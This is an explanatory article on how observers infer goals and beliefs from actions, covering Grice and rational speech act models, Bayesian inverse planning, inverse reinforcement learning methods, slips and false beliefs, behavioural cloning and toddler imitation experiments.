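# Pragmatic action interpretation: how observers infer intentions from actions, and what it means for learning from demonstrations

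## The problem of reading intentions from actions

Action interpretation means inferring what someone wants, believes or is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Machine learning researchers would like machines to do it too, so that machines can learn what people want by watching them. A recurring complication is that people often know someone is watching and act differently because of it.

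A parent on the way out of the door ties a shoe quickly. When showing a child how to tie it, the same parent slows down, exaggerates the loops, stops at the awkward part and perhaps does it again. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, point out that these oddities help the child tell essential movements from incidental ones.

The shoe ends up tied whether or not the parent pauses. An observer who considers only what the parent was trying to achieve therefore infers the same goal both times and has to attribute the pauses to clumsiness. Ho and colleagues call this literal action interpretation. They call it pragmatic action interpretation when the observer also considers what the parent was trying to show, and so can learn from the pauses. The term "pragmatic" comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context adds to the meaning of words.

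### Why an action does not fix an intention

Even when nobody is trying to show anything, an action usually fits several intentions. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, describes a small world with four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Someone fetches a gun, which is a step in both hunting and robbing a bank, so the observer can conclude only that the person is doing one or the other. The same person then walks to a bank. This still doesn't prove robbery, since a hunter may cash a cheque on the way to the woods. Kautz's system infers robbery by making a simplicity assumption, which is that all the observed steps belong to one plan unless there is reason to think otherwise.

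Most people would hesitate to conclude that someone who gets a gun and goes to a bank plans to rob it, because hunters are far more common than bank robbers. Kautz grants that a probabilistic approach handles this better than pure logic does. Under Bayes' rule, the observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by how probable the observed action would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that hunting starts out 99 times as probable as robbery. Both plans need a gun, so seeing the gun doesn't change the odds. A robber is certain to go to the bank, while a hunter stops there one time in fifty. The trip to the bank therefore reduces the odds to 99/50 to 1, which leaves hunting about twice as probable as robbery.

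Goals also leave much behaviour unexplained. Kautz gives the example of a person who walks to a particular supermarket. The plan to buy food explains why the person goes to some supermarket, but not why they walk instead of driving. Because the goal doesn't determine such details, a demonstrator can vary them to convey a message.

To apply Bayes' rule, the observer needs a model of how people choose, which gives the probability of each action under each goal. In the standard model, a *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as where a person is standing. An *action* leads from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A *plan* specifies which action to take in each state. A *demonstration* is the sequence of states and actions that the observer sees, and the *demonstrator* is the agent who produces it, whether or not that agent is teaching. A *reward function* represents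 what the demonstrator wants by assigning a number to each outcome. In an example from Ho and colleagues, red tomatoes keep you healthy and green ones make you sick, so red tomatoes have a high reward and green ones a low reward, and someone who knows this will eat the red ones.

People do not always pick the best option, so most models assume *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. Given two equally good options, the demonstrator picks each half the time. If one is better by one unit, the demonstrator picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is better by three units, about 95%. Small mistakes are therefore common and large ones rare. A further parameter sets how strongly choices depend on differences in value, from choosing at random to always choosing the best option.

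Planning goes from a reward function to actions, and *inverse planning* works backward from actions to the goals or beliefs that would have led a roughly rational planner to choose them.

### Why a machine would learn a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that make this inference, using demonstrations to infer a reward function. Designers can instead write the reward function themselves, but Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, start from the observation that they very easily get it wrong. If a designer rewards a delivery robot for short routes and forgets to mention lawns, the robot will drive over them. People who cross the same ground every day already avoid the lawns, so their behaviour contains information that the designer forgot to supply or could not have put into numbers.

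If a machine only ever faced the same situation again, it could simply copy what people do. A reward function is useful because it also applies in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Ho and colleagues argue similarly that, in teaching, showing differs from doing only when the teacher has something to convey beyond the task at hand. Otherwise, the best way to teach is to do the task well and let the learner imitate it.

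IRL and related methods that learn from comparisons or corrections assume that human behaviour is close to optimal for the objective the machine is trying to infer. Milli and Dragan find this sensible for a car that learns by observing human drivers, who are trying to get somewhere rather than teach the car. The assumption is less reliable when the human knows that the machine is learning and wants it to learn well, since the best way to teach an objective may not be the best way to pursue it.

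### Doing and showing

Ho and colleagues build on a distinction between instrumental and belief-directed action, which they credit to a 2012 paper by Shafto, Goodman and Frank. An agent chooses an *instrumental* action to change the world, without regard to any observer, as when a cyclist pedals to get to work. A *belief-directed* action is meant, at least in part, to influence what an observer believes. Someone who fishes to show a friend how still wants the fish, but also wants the friend to understand what the rod does.

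The parent's two aims, tying the shoe and teaching the child, often compete. Slow, exaggerated movements help the child understand but are a worse way to get the shoe tied, so the parent has to trade one aim against the other. The parent also has to predict how a movement will affect both the laces and the child's beliefs. Ho and colleagues assume that the demonstrator predicts the effect on beliefs by relying on the observer's ordinary ability to infer goals from actions. In effect, the parent considers what the child would conclude from a movement if the child took it for plain shoe-tying, and picks movements that lead to the right conclusion.

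Belief-directed action can be deceptive, as when a card player hesitates over a strong hand to make an opponent think it is weak. The narrower term *pedagogic demonstrator* refers to someone who wants to inform the observer truthfully, and most of the formal work concerns such demonstrators.

### The model from language

The idea of reading an action for its message comes from the study of conversation. If a friend tells you, "I ate some of the pizza," you expect to find some left, even though the sentence would still be true if the friend had eaten all of it. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. When a speaker uses the weaker word on a scale, here "some," the listener infers that the stronger word, "all," does not apply.

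The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation expect one another to cooperate, and that this expectation breaks down into maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what you have grounds for, be relevant, and be clear. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) explains how a listener gets from "some" to "not all". The speaker chose "some" although "all" would have been relevant and more informative. A speaker who knew that "all" was true would have said so. This speaker is in a position to know, so "all" is false. The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about knowledge, so a friend who only glimpsed the pizza box in the dark tells you much less by saying "some".

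Grice meant this to apply to actions as well as words. One of his stated aims was to treat talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior", and he gave each group of maxims a counterpart in practical work. Someone helping to repair a car, for instance, should hand over exactly as many screws as the job calls for at that point. He also held that an action can mean something in the full sense in which a sentence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains this with a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. You work out that she wants you to believe your own lights are off, and the fact that she wants this is part of your reason for believing it. Grice contrasted such cases with Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wanted Salome to believe that John was dead, and wanted her to see that he wanted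 it, but the head was enough to convince her without working out what he intended.

Grice's maxims were hard to turn into predictions. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank replace them with the single assumption that speakers choose words to be useful to a listener. Their rational speech act models have three layers. A *literal listener* takes sentences at face value. A *speaker* picks the sentence that would best inform that literal listener. A *pragmatic listener* uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker meant from the sentence the speaker chose.

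Degen gives an example with four cookies, of which Alex may have eaten any number. A literal listener who hears that Alex ate "some" considers one, two, three and four equally probable, at 25% each. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four can say "all", which would make the literal listener certain of the truth, or "some", which would leave the truth at 25%. In the simplest version of the model, this speaker says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. A speaker who knows that Alex ate one, two or three can only say "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives four cookies a fifth of the weight of each other number, and the probability that Alex ate them all drops from 25% to about 6%. The speaker's choice follows the same exponential rule as Boltzmann-rational action.

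There is decent evidence that people interpret words in roughly this way. In experiments that Goodman and Frank review, participants divided $100 among the shapes a speaker might have meant, and their average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. But the strength of the inference varies a good deal from one pair of words to another, according to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). It also depends on the listener knowing what else the speaker could have said. In one study, most five-year-olds accepted that "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three had jumped, yet even three-year-olds show signs of making such inferences in games where the alternatives are objects in plain view. An observer of actions similarly needs to know what else the demonstrator could have done.

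Roundabout expressions are a closer parallel to shoe-tying. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) discusses the phrase "cause to die", which suggests that the death was unusual in some way. The listener looks for an explanation that would make the odd wording unsurprising, and a child watching an exaggerated loop can do the same with the odd movement.

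The analogy with language is weakest at the bottom layer, the literal observer. Words have conventional meanings that a literal listener can use, but a loop in a shoelace has no agreed meaning. Ho and colleagues answer that an action gets its "literal" meaning from the goal it would serve if the agent were simply pursuing that goal. In one respect, this gives the theory of action better support than the theory of language, because literal observers of action exist. Anyone who watches a stranger run for a bus is right to interpret the action literally. By contrast, *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no useful place in Grice's account, and Degen describes it as a "dummy" component that implies nothing about real listeners.

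### Watching through a keyhole

Researchers in plan recognition, Kautz's area of artificial intelligence, made a similar distinction decades earlier. Kautz credits the terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen, who in 1981 separated *keyhole* recognition from *intended* recognition. In intended recognition, but not in keyhole recognition, the observer can assume that the agent is deliberately arranging its actions to make its intentions clear. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adds *obstructed* recognition, where the agent knows about the observer and tries not to be understood.

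According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the vast majority of methods at that time assumed that the agent was unaware of the observer, a setting known as keyhole recognition. Sohrabi and McIlraith argue that this assumption is sometimes too narrow. They propose a form of plan recognition in which the actor may be trying to bring about a state of knowledge or belief, and the model includes the observer.

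"Pragmatic action interpretation" is a newer term from cognitive science. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) presented a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration. In classic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), by contrast, the machine learns from demonstrations that nobody planned as lessons. A second preliminary version of the work followed in 2018, then a preprint of the full paper in December 2020 and the journal version in 2021. The full paper formally defines the term as inferring a demonstrator's intentions on the assumption that the demonstrator planned with a literal observer's inferences in mind. In robotics, Milli and Dragan call a robot that makes this assumption "pedagogic" and mention that others call it "pragmatic".

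### A walk across the park

Milli and Dragan also give an example small enough to work through by hand. A walker has to cross a park and can go over the grass or along the pavement, which are equally convenient. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. The walker knows whether the park also allows walking on the grass. The observer does not know, thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and wants to find out by watching the walker cross once.

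There are two candidate reward functions. Under the first, both routes are worth the same, and a walker who ignores the observer picks each surface half the time. Under the second, stepping on the grass carries a penalty. A Boltzmann-rational walker would still occasionally step on the grass, but the penalty in this example is so large that the probability rounds to zero.

| | Walker takes the grass | Walker takes the pavement |
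|---|---|---|
| Grass allowed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |

These figures apply only if the walker is not trying to make their intentions clear to the observer.

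## The literal observer: inverse planning

The table for the park lists the two possible rules and how a walker would behave under each. The observer uses it to find how probable the observed crossing is under each rule, then applies Bayes' rule to update a starting belief of 1/2 that walking on the grass is allowed.

Suppose the walker takes the pavement. The probability of this was 1/2 if the grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 1/2 gives 1/4 and 1/2, and rescaling these products to add up to one gives 1/3 and 2/3. The belief that the grass is allowed therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the walker had taken the grass, the products would have been 1/4 and 0, and the belief would have risen to 1.

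A single step on the grass shows that the walker may use it. A walk on the pavement is only weak evidence against this, because a walker who may use the grass still takes the pavement half the time. If the same walker takes the pavement a second and a third time, choosing afresh each time, the observer's belief that the walker may use the grass falls to 1/5 and then to 1/9.

### The probability of a demonstration

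Most demonstrations involve more than one choice, and events don't always follow the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore separate how the demonstrator chooses a plan from how the plan turns out:

P(D | W, G) = Σ_π P(D | π, W) × P(π | W, G)

Here D is the demonstration, W is how the world works, G is the demonstrator's goals expressed as a reward function, and π is a plan. The last factor is the probability that someone with those goals would choose the plan. The factor before it is the probability that the plan would produce the events the observer saw. The sum runs over all the plans the demonstrator might have had, because the observer sees the events but cannot see the plan.

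The separation matters if, for example, the park has a gate that is shut one time in five, forcing walkers who set out for the grass to use the pavement. If the grass is allowed, half the walkers plan to take the pavement and do so. The other half plan to take the grass, but a fifth of them end up on the pavement. The probability of seeing a walker on the pavement is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/5, or 0.6, while under the ban it is still 1. After one pavement crossing, the belief that the grass is allowed falls only to 3/8, since a shut gate might explain why the walker used the pavement. The same factor can also account for slips, in which the demonstrator makes a mistake in carrying out the plan.

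The literal observer then updates by Bayes' rule, where b is the belief before the demonstration, b′ is the belief after it, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

b′(W, G | D) ∝ P(D | W, G) × b(W, G)

The observer forms beliefs about the world as well as about the actor's goals. An observer who sees a local driver turn back from a side street can infer that the street is blocked without looking down it.

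### How rational is the demonstrator?

The Boltzmann-rational choice rule multiplies each option's value by a number, β, which sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. Its inverse, 1/β, is called the temperature, after a formula in physics.

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be going to the station or the library, and turns left. Turning left is one unit better than turning right for someone going to the station, and one unit worse for someone going to the library. If β is 1, the observer's belief that the stranger is going to the station rises from 50% to 73%. If β is 5, it rises to over 99%. If β is 0, it stays at 50%, because someone who chooses at random is equally likely to turn left whichever place they are going to.

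With a very high β, the observer treats the stranger as infallible, so a single wrong turn rules out the true destination for good. As Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009) describe in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, a high β explains shortest paths very well but erratic ones very badly, while a low β explains most paths moderately well but none closely. Raising β also doesn't break ties. However rational, a walker who may use the grass is indifferent between the two routes, so a single pavement crossing can never push the belief below 1/3.

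Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices arrived independently at the same exponential formula. In the economists' version, people always choose the best option, and their choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything they take into account. For example, a walker who seems to wander may be avoiding puddles that the researcher can't see.

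### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, A, B or C. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. In the model, every step before the alien arrives carries a penalty, so a rational alien takes the shortest path.

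The maze had a wall in the middle, sometimes with a gap in it. When the alien walked around a wall that had a gap, participants thought B was a less likely goal, because an alien going to B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. The same path around a solid wall did not make them think B was less likely. So participants considered what the alien could have done as well as what it did.

The experimenters compared four models. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal and any detour is noise. In the second, the alien can change its mind. In the third, it can have a subgoal, such as a place to visit on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the alien's latest move and takes the goal to be whatever the alien just moved toward.

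In a second experiment, 16 new participants saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched up to four journeys by the same alien and judged whether it would take a direct or a roundabout path from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, calculated on cases not used to tune the model.

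| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal and subgoal models did badly in the second experiment because they give the same answer for every point on a path, while people's answers changed along the way. In the third experiment, the changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of mind and so predicted that further detours would be random. People instead inferred a stopover when journeys from different starting points all passed through the same spot, and they were more confident when the spot was far out of the way. Similarly, if a neighbour always comes home past the supermarket, wherever they are coming from, we infer that they are stopping there.

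An observer could explain any wiggle in a path by adding enough stopovers to the inferred goal. But complicated goals have lower prior probabilities, so under Bayes' rule the observer favors one only if it explains the path much better than a simpler goal does.

A different model matched people's judgments best in the third experiment, which is a little awkward for the theory. To explain this, Baker and colleagues calculated how well each model accounted for the aliens' movements, without using people's judgments. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the judgments. Perhaps people choose the kind of goal, as well as the particular goal, that best explains what they see. This explanation is plausible, though Baker and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results.

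### Beliefs as well as desires

The aliens knew the layout of the maze, but people often act on false or incomplete beliefs, and an observer who ignores this will misread them. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues extended the model to infer beliefs and desires together.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the other parking spot, where a Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so no observer could identify it as his favourite by asking which object he was moving toward.

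The model handles this by tracking what the student can see from each position. The student starts with some belief about the far spot, updates it when the spot comes into view, and at each step takes the action that looks best given his belief and tastes, with some noise. The observer considers many combinations of starting beliefs and tastes, and weighs each by how well it predicts the whole walk.

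Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online knew which food the person preferred and instead had to work out from his path where three food carts stood. Someone who glances at the north cart, goes to look at the west one and then returns north has probably found his favourite cart closed in the west and settled for his second choice.

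The researchers again tested simpler models. One assumed that the person already knew where everything was, and another assumed that walking took no effort. A third predicted people's ratings directly from cues such as movement toward a truck, without inferring mental states.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
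| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model was the only one that did well on all three tasks. Its figure for desires is less impressive than it looks, because almost all of the agreement came from differences between seven scenario types, such as "goes to look, then comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had essentially no relation to people's ratings, though its predictions about beliefs did somewhat better. The researchers left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent, so the experiment doesn't show what people infer from flawed planning.

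### From goals to reward functions

A psychologist runs this calculation to see whether it matches people's judgments. An engineer can run the same calculation to find out what people want. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the short list of destinations with reward functions that assign a number to every state. For each reward function R, the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s is

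P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the total future reward from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α does the same job as β. The machine multiplies these probabilities over all the observed actions, multiplies the result by a prior, and rescales. The prior can express what kind of task it is. If the demonstrator is probably trying to reach something, for instance, most states should have low rewards and a few should have high ones.

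The result is a probability for every reward function, which is useful because several usually fit the observed actions. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of a demonstrator who keeps returning to a state that leads by chance to one of two other states or back to itself. The demonstrator may like that state or either of the other two. They prove that a machine acting under this uncertainty does best on average if it plans for the probability-weighted mean of the reward functions. In the park, a robot that has seen one pavement crossing would plan as if stepping on the grass carried two thirds of the full penalty. It would keep off the grass, since the pavement is just as convenient.

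Maximum-likelihood IRL drops the prior and returns only the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a single path that crosses a small grid to a goal without touching any puddles. The algorithm infers that the goal is worth a lot and that puddles are worse than dry ground, a reward function that gives the path a probability of about 17%. But the path is one of many shortest routes to the goal, so the demonstrator may not have cared about puddles. Bayesian IRL would keep some probability on that explanation, which maximum-likelihood IRL discards.

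The method is simple and can work well. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms on a larger grid, and theirs earned the most reward once it had about 30 demonstrations.

Maximum-entropy IRL also fits a reward function, but it uses a different model of the demonstrator. Bayesian and maximum-likelihood IRL assume that the demonstrator makes a noisy choice at each step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead assigns probabilities to whole paths, so that a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

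They show the difference with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. A demonstrator who chooses step by step takes the separate path half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, each path has a probability of one third. The step-by-step probabilities also change on the return journey, even though the roads and their rewards are the same, because the forks come in a different order. An observer who relies on these probabilities could mistake an effect of the road layout for the demonstrator's preference.

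The name comes from how the method assigns probabilities to paths. It considers only assignments that match the demonstrations' average values for certain features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and picks the most random one to avoid adding preferences that the data don't support. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) restates the rule for fitting the rewards, which is to adjust them by the difference between the features of the demonstrations and those the current rewards predict. If drivers use motorways more than predicted, the reward for motorways goes up.

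Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose routes covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance, compared with 77% for the step-by-step model and 72% for predicting the fastest route. The gain in overlap over the step-by-step model was small, but the maximum-entropy model assigned a typical route nearly three times as much probability.

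When actions have uncertain outcomes, the original maximum-entropy IRL method uses an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular form of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). Maximum-entropy IRL also overlaps with Bayesian IRL. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Choi and Kim with the suggestion that maximum-entropy IRL and several other methods are forms of Bayesian inference in which the machine keeps only the most probable reward function.

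### Why the calculation is expensive

To score a candidate goal, the observer has to solve the planning problem that someone with that goal would face. With three possible destinations in a small maze, the observer needs only three plans. Bayesian IRL considers a continuous range of reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples them, moving in small steps between similar ones. A small step rarely changes the best plan by much, so the algorithm can update the old plan instead of starting again.

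Even a single planning problem can be too large to solve. Rawat and Rust note that a standard method goes through all the states repeatedly, and that the work in each round grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables with ten possible values each make a million states, and one round then takes about a trillion operations per action, unless the problem has structure the method can exploit.

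Whole paths are harder to handle, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backward from the end and adding up the possibilities at each junction. Uncertain beliefs make the problem harder still, because the demonstrator's plan must cover what to do after each thing they might see. Baker and colleagues note that exact planning of this kind is intractable in general, and they used approximations even for their small maps.

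MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, found that planning only a few steps ahead greatly reduced the computation IRL needs, and that IRL still handled new situations better than plain imitation. With enough engineering, IRL can handle very large problems. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. They know of no larger published application of IRL.

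### The case for cheaper cues

People seem to read intentions at a glance, so they probably don't solve all these planning problems in their heads. They may instead rely on simple associations, such as "she wants what she is reaching for". Some of the results above are consistent with this. In the first maze experiment, the rule based only on the latest move reached a correlation of 0.96, against 0.97 for the best planning model. In the first food-truck experiment, motion cues predicted people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model did.

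The cues predict people's judgments less well in cases designed to separate them from planning. In some maze trials, the alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. The simple rule rated A and B about equal, but people remembered the detour and thought A nearly twice as likely as B. The motion-cue model for the food trucks also needed new weights for each task, ten in the first experiment and 48 in the second. Even with all 48, it predicted the cart judgments much less well than the full model.

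A more general reply is that the theory describes the problem people solve and leaves open how they solve it. Baker and colleagues take this position, as do Ho and colleagues, and it goes back to the vision scientist David Marr. People might, for example, guess the student's tastes first and then use that guess to work out what he believed. Baker and colleagues also suggest that something like a neural network could learn to produce quick approximate answers without planning each time.

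This reply makes the theory harder to refute, since any procedure that gives roughly the right answers is compatible with it. But the theory can still fail if people follow the simple cue when it disagrees with the full calculation.

Even if inverse planning matched people's judgments perfectly, those judgments could still be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be rational even when they are not. If so, inverse planning could describe human observers well and still mislead a machine that used it to infer what people want.

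## When the observed action is not the intended one

Someone crossing the park can step on the grass without having chosen to walk there, for example because they stumbled or jumped aside for a bicycle. The literal observer has ignored this possibility so far, which is why a single step on the grass made them certain that the park allows it.

Suppose instead that walkers end up on the surface they did not intend one time in ten, whichever they aim for. If the park allows walking on the grass, half of all walkers aim for it and half aim for the pavement. Slips in the two directions cancel out, so half still end up on the grass. If the park forbids it, everyone aims for the pavement, and a tenth step on the grass by mistake. The table shows what three observers conclude from one step on the grass, each starting from a belief of 1/2.

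| Observer | Probability of what they saw if grass is allowed | Probability if grass is forbidden | Belief that grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores slips | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Allows for slips | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Knows this step was a slip | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The third observer may have seen the walker trip onto the grass. This means that the walker was aiming for the pavement, which walkers do twice as often under a ban. The footprint therefore lowers the third observer's belief that there is no ban, although it raised the second observer's. The third observer ends up with the same belief as someone who saw an ordinary walk on the pavement.

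The figure of 0.83 is a weighted average of two cases. The second observer thinks there is a three in four chance that the step was deliberate, in which case the park certainly allows it, and a one in four chance that it was a slip, in which case the belief that the park allows it should be 1/3. Anything that helps to tell the two cases apart, such as the walker saying "whoops", moves the belief toward 1 or 1/3.

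An observer who allows for slips can also recover from a misleading event. Suppose 100 people cross a park where walking on the grass is forbidden, and ten of them step on it. As soon as one person does, an observer who ignores slips becomes certain that walking on the grass is allowed, and no later evidence can change their mind. An observer who allows for slips expects about 50 people to step on the grass if it is allowed and about ten if it is forbidden, so they end up practically certain that it is forbidden.

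### Where the gap can arise

Slips are only one reason an observed action can differ from what the demonstrator intended or would have wanted. Each of the other reasons requires a different addition to the observer's model, and an observer who leaves it out infers a different false preference.

| Source of the gap | Example | What the observer must model | False preference otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
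| Slip of the body | A walker stumbles onto the grass | How often actions miss, and in which direction | The walker likes the grass |
| Chance in the environment | A shut gate sends a walker to the pavement | How often plans turn out differently | The walker prefers the pavement |
| Noisy choice | A hurried shopper joins the slower queue | How strongly choices depend on value | The shopper likes waiting |
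| Flawed plan | Someone walks to the shop without their wallet and turns back | How far ahead people plan | They wanted a walk, not groceries |
| False belief about how the world works | A driver brakes too late on ice | What the driver expects braking to do | The driver enjoys skidding |
| Poor view | From a distance, the edge of the pavement looks like grass | How often the observer misperceives | The walker likes the grass |

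Slips are easy to confuse with noisy choices because both look like random error, but they differ in what the person intended. The hurried shopper intended to join the worse queue, whereas the walker who stumbled onto the grass did not intend to step there. Once an observer knows that a choice was careless, it is weaker evidence of what the person wants, but an action known to be a slip can be evidence that the person wanted the opposite.

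A poor view affects the calculation in the same way as a clumsy walker. If the observer confuses the two surfaces one time in ten, an apparent step on the grass also gives a belief of 0.83. However, the observer can correct a misperception, unlike a slip, by looking again.

More data helps an observer correct for some of these errors but makes others more misleading. Stumbles and misperceptions vary from one occasion to the next, so an observer who allows for them can average them out. A false belief produces the same mistake every time. If the driver brakes late on every icy morning because of a false belief about the road, an observer who attributes mistakes to chance becomes more and more confident that the driver wants to skid.

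Ho and colleagues' formula separates how a demonstrator chooses a plan from how the plan turns out. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, divide the process more finely. In their model, the agent has a goal, forms or extends a plan, takes an action, and thereby changes the state of the world, which the observer then sees more or less accurately. Each step has its own probabilities, so the observer can put a slip, a shut gate and a poor view in different places. A false belief about how the world works enters at the planning step, because the agent plans with the wrong model. (An observer can also be wrong about whether the demonstrator is teaching, but that is a mistake about the purpose of the action.)

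### Copying the slip

In *behavioural cloning*, a machine avoids this modelling by learning directly which action people take in each situation, without inferring what they want. A robot that clones the 100 walkers above learns to head for the grass one time in ten, even though the park forbids it and nobody meant to go there. If the robot is as clumsy as the walkers, it ends up on the grass 18% of the time, because it adds its own slips to the ones it copied. A robot that infers the ban aims for the pavement every time and ends up on the grass only when it slips.

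A simple fix is to copy only the most common action in each situation. That would keep this robot off the grass, and it may be good enough when slips are rare and the machine has seen each situation many times. It does not correct mistakes that most people make, and it fails if the demonstrator never succeeds, because the machine then has no successful action to copy.

### Toddlers and failed attempts

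Psychologists have used failed attempts to find out whether young children copy what a person does or what that person means to do. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to people, explains why successful attempts can't answer this question. If someone wants to open a box and opens it, the goal and the outcome are the same, so an observer who responds correctly could be responding to either.

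In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys he had built so that no child could have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when someone pulled hard on both ends. Some children watched an adult pull it apart, while others watched the adult try three times, with a hand slipping off one end each time. This second group also saw the adult miss a button with a stick and drop a string of beads beside a container, without showing any disappointment. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

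Children who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials (80%), compared with 38 of 50 (76%) for children who had seen it succeed. The rate was 24% in a control group where the adult had not touched the toys and 20% in another where the adult had handled them in other ways. The children who saw failures did not seem to find the intended act by trial and error. They took about five seconds on average, not significantly longer than the four seconds taken by children who had seen the full act.

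In the second control group, the adult did arbitrary things such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward, and nine of the ten children copied at least one of these acts. So toddlers copied pointless movements that looked deliberate, but when the adult pretended to try something and fail, they did what the adult had seemed to be trying to do.

Meltzoff then tested 60 more children using only the dumbbell. Half saw a person's hands slip off it, and half saw mechanical pincers make much the same movements. 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching the person, but only 10% did after watching the machine. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects.

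Later experiments cast some doubt on this conclusion. Toddlers who learned what the toys could do, or saw the relevant parts placed close together, completed as many acts in 20 seconds as toddlers who had seen failed attempts. In another experiment, toddlers completed about as many acts after seeing objects move without anyone acting on them as after seeing a person fail. A failed attempt may therefore work partly by drawing attention to the right part of the toy. A child who watches someone repeatedly bring beads to the edge of a cup can see where the beads could go without thinking about what that person wants.

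Accidents provide a different test, because the movement and its result can both be complete. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, had an adult perform pairs of actions that made a toy do something interesting. The adult said "There!" after intentional actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. Twenty infants copied almost twice as many intentional actions as accidental ones. An observer who discounts accidents would do the same, but the infants might instead have heard "Woops!" as a mild warning, without understanding that the action was an accident.

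Researchers now use both tasks to measure children's development. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes a task in which the experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!". A child scores a point for pressing the button and leaving the lid alone. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* describes a study in which 73 children of about 18 months had to complete acts that an experimenter had failed to perform. Such studies rely on the original findings more than they test them. The original groups were small, with ten children per condition in Meltzoff's first experiment.

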